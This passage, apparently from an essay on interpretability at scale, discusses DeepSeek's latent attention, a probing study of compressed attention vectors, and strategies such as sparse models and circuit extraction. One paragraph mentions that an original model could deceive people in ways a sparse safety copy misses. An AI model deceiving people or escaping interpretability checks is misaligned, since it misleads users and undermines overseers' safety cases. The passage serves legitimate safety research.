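Some of the largest deployed models already restrict attention to save memory. DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention in DeepSeek-V2 and used it again in DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, nearly 100 times as many as OLMo-7B. Each layer first compresses a token's vector $x$ into a much shorter vector $c$. Every head $h$ then computes its value and most of its key from $c$:

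$$c = \text{Norm}(W_D\, x), \qquad k_h = W_K^h\, c, \qquad v_h = W_V^h\, c$$

A small separate part of the key carries the token's position.

This design limits a vector's length but not its number of non-zero entries, so every number in $c$ can be active at once. It also keeps every attention edge. A shortage of dimensions led to superposition in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, so compression could make the vectors harder to read. But all the heads in a layer read from one short vector, so researchers have a single place to look for the content those heads use.

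S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, examined a model of this kind with 114 million parameters. It compresses 512 numbers to 128. They trained simple classifiers to recover properties of a token from the compressed vector and from the full residual stream. In layer 12, the classifiers had these accuracies:

| Property | Compressed vector | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the token names a character | 95.5% | 95.5% |
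| Part of speech | 89.1% | 97.5% |
| Which token it is | 73.4% | 96.5% |
| Position in the text, in 16 ranges | 21.7% | 37.2% |

The results support a weaker claim than the conclusion that the compressed vector keeps content and discards position. Random guessing among 16 ranges would be right 6.25% of the time, so an accuracy of 21.7% means the vector keeps some information about position. The question about characters has only two answers, and if most tokens don't name a character, a classifier that always predicted "no" would also score well.

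All five induction heads that S and colleagues found were in layer 12, whereas Olsson and colleagues had found them spread over several layers in ordinary transformers. If other compressed models have the same pattern, some circuits would be easier to locate. But S and colleagues compared their model with earlier findings, not with an ordinary transformer trained on the same data, so something other than compression could be the cause. They also acknowledge that their measure of each layer's importance shows only correlation.

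On average, fewer than half of the compression matrices' 128 dimensions were needed to retain 99% of their energy. This weakens the worry that a narrow vector must be crowded, at least in a small model adapted to children's stories. None of this shows that compressed attention is easier to interpret than ordinary attention. DeepSeek's later designs also select or merge tokens, which adds more steps to interpret.

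### Four responses to the problem of scale

Gao and colleagues mainly hope to build a fully interpretable sparse model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, to study rather than to replace frontier models. Its circuits might help researchers work out what to look for in larger dense models, much as biologists learn about human cells from yeast because the two share much of their machinery. The plan depends on similar circuits appearing in both sparse and dense models, and so far the evidence for this is only indirect. For example, both kinds of model make the same mistakes on long lists. Researchers would also learn little from a GPT-3-level model about abilities that appear only in stronger ones.

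The same researchers propose making sparse copies of a large model for narrow but important kinds of behaviour, such as deception, refusal or goal-seeking. Bridges would connect each copy to the original. This would take fewer resources than trying to understand the whole model, and they think the result could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. However, the copy would learn only from the examples its developers chose. If the original deceives people in ways those examples don't cover, the copy could miss the mechanism.

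Other researchers start from a finished model. Draye and colleagues retrain its attention. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead look for circuits in the weights of dense pretrained transformers, partly because training sparse models or separate sparse representations takes substantial computation. Arora and colleagues trace circuits directly through ordinary MLP neurons, without a new set of units. If that works for large models, developers could avoid the drawbacks of a constraint, but they would still have to deal with polysemantic neurons.

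The most pessimistic possibility is that capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no short description. Gao and colleagues raise this possibility and accept that it would limit attempts to reverse-engineer models completely. A rule for closing quotation marks fits in a sentence, but a good translation may depend on thousands of facts about words and situations that don't reduce to anything simpler. Sparse training could then separate those facts from one another without reducing their number.

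This possibility is less of a problem for more limited goals. Barez and colleagues distinguish ambitious interpretability, which seeks a complete mechanistic understanding, from pragmatic interpretability, which develops safety interventions and judges them on proxy tasks. A pragmatic researcher could use a sparse model to find one direction that affects whether the model refuses a request, then test it on new requests, without explaining the rest of how the model answers.
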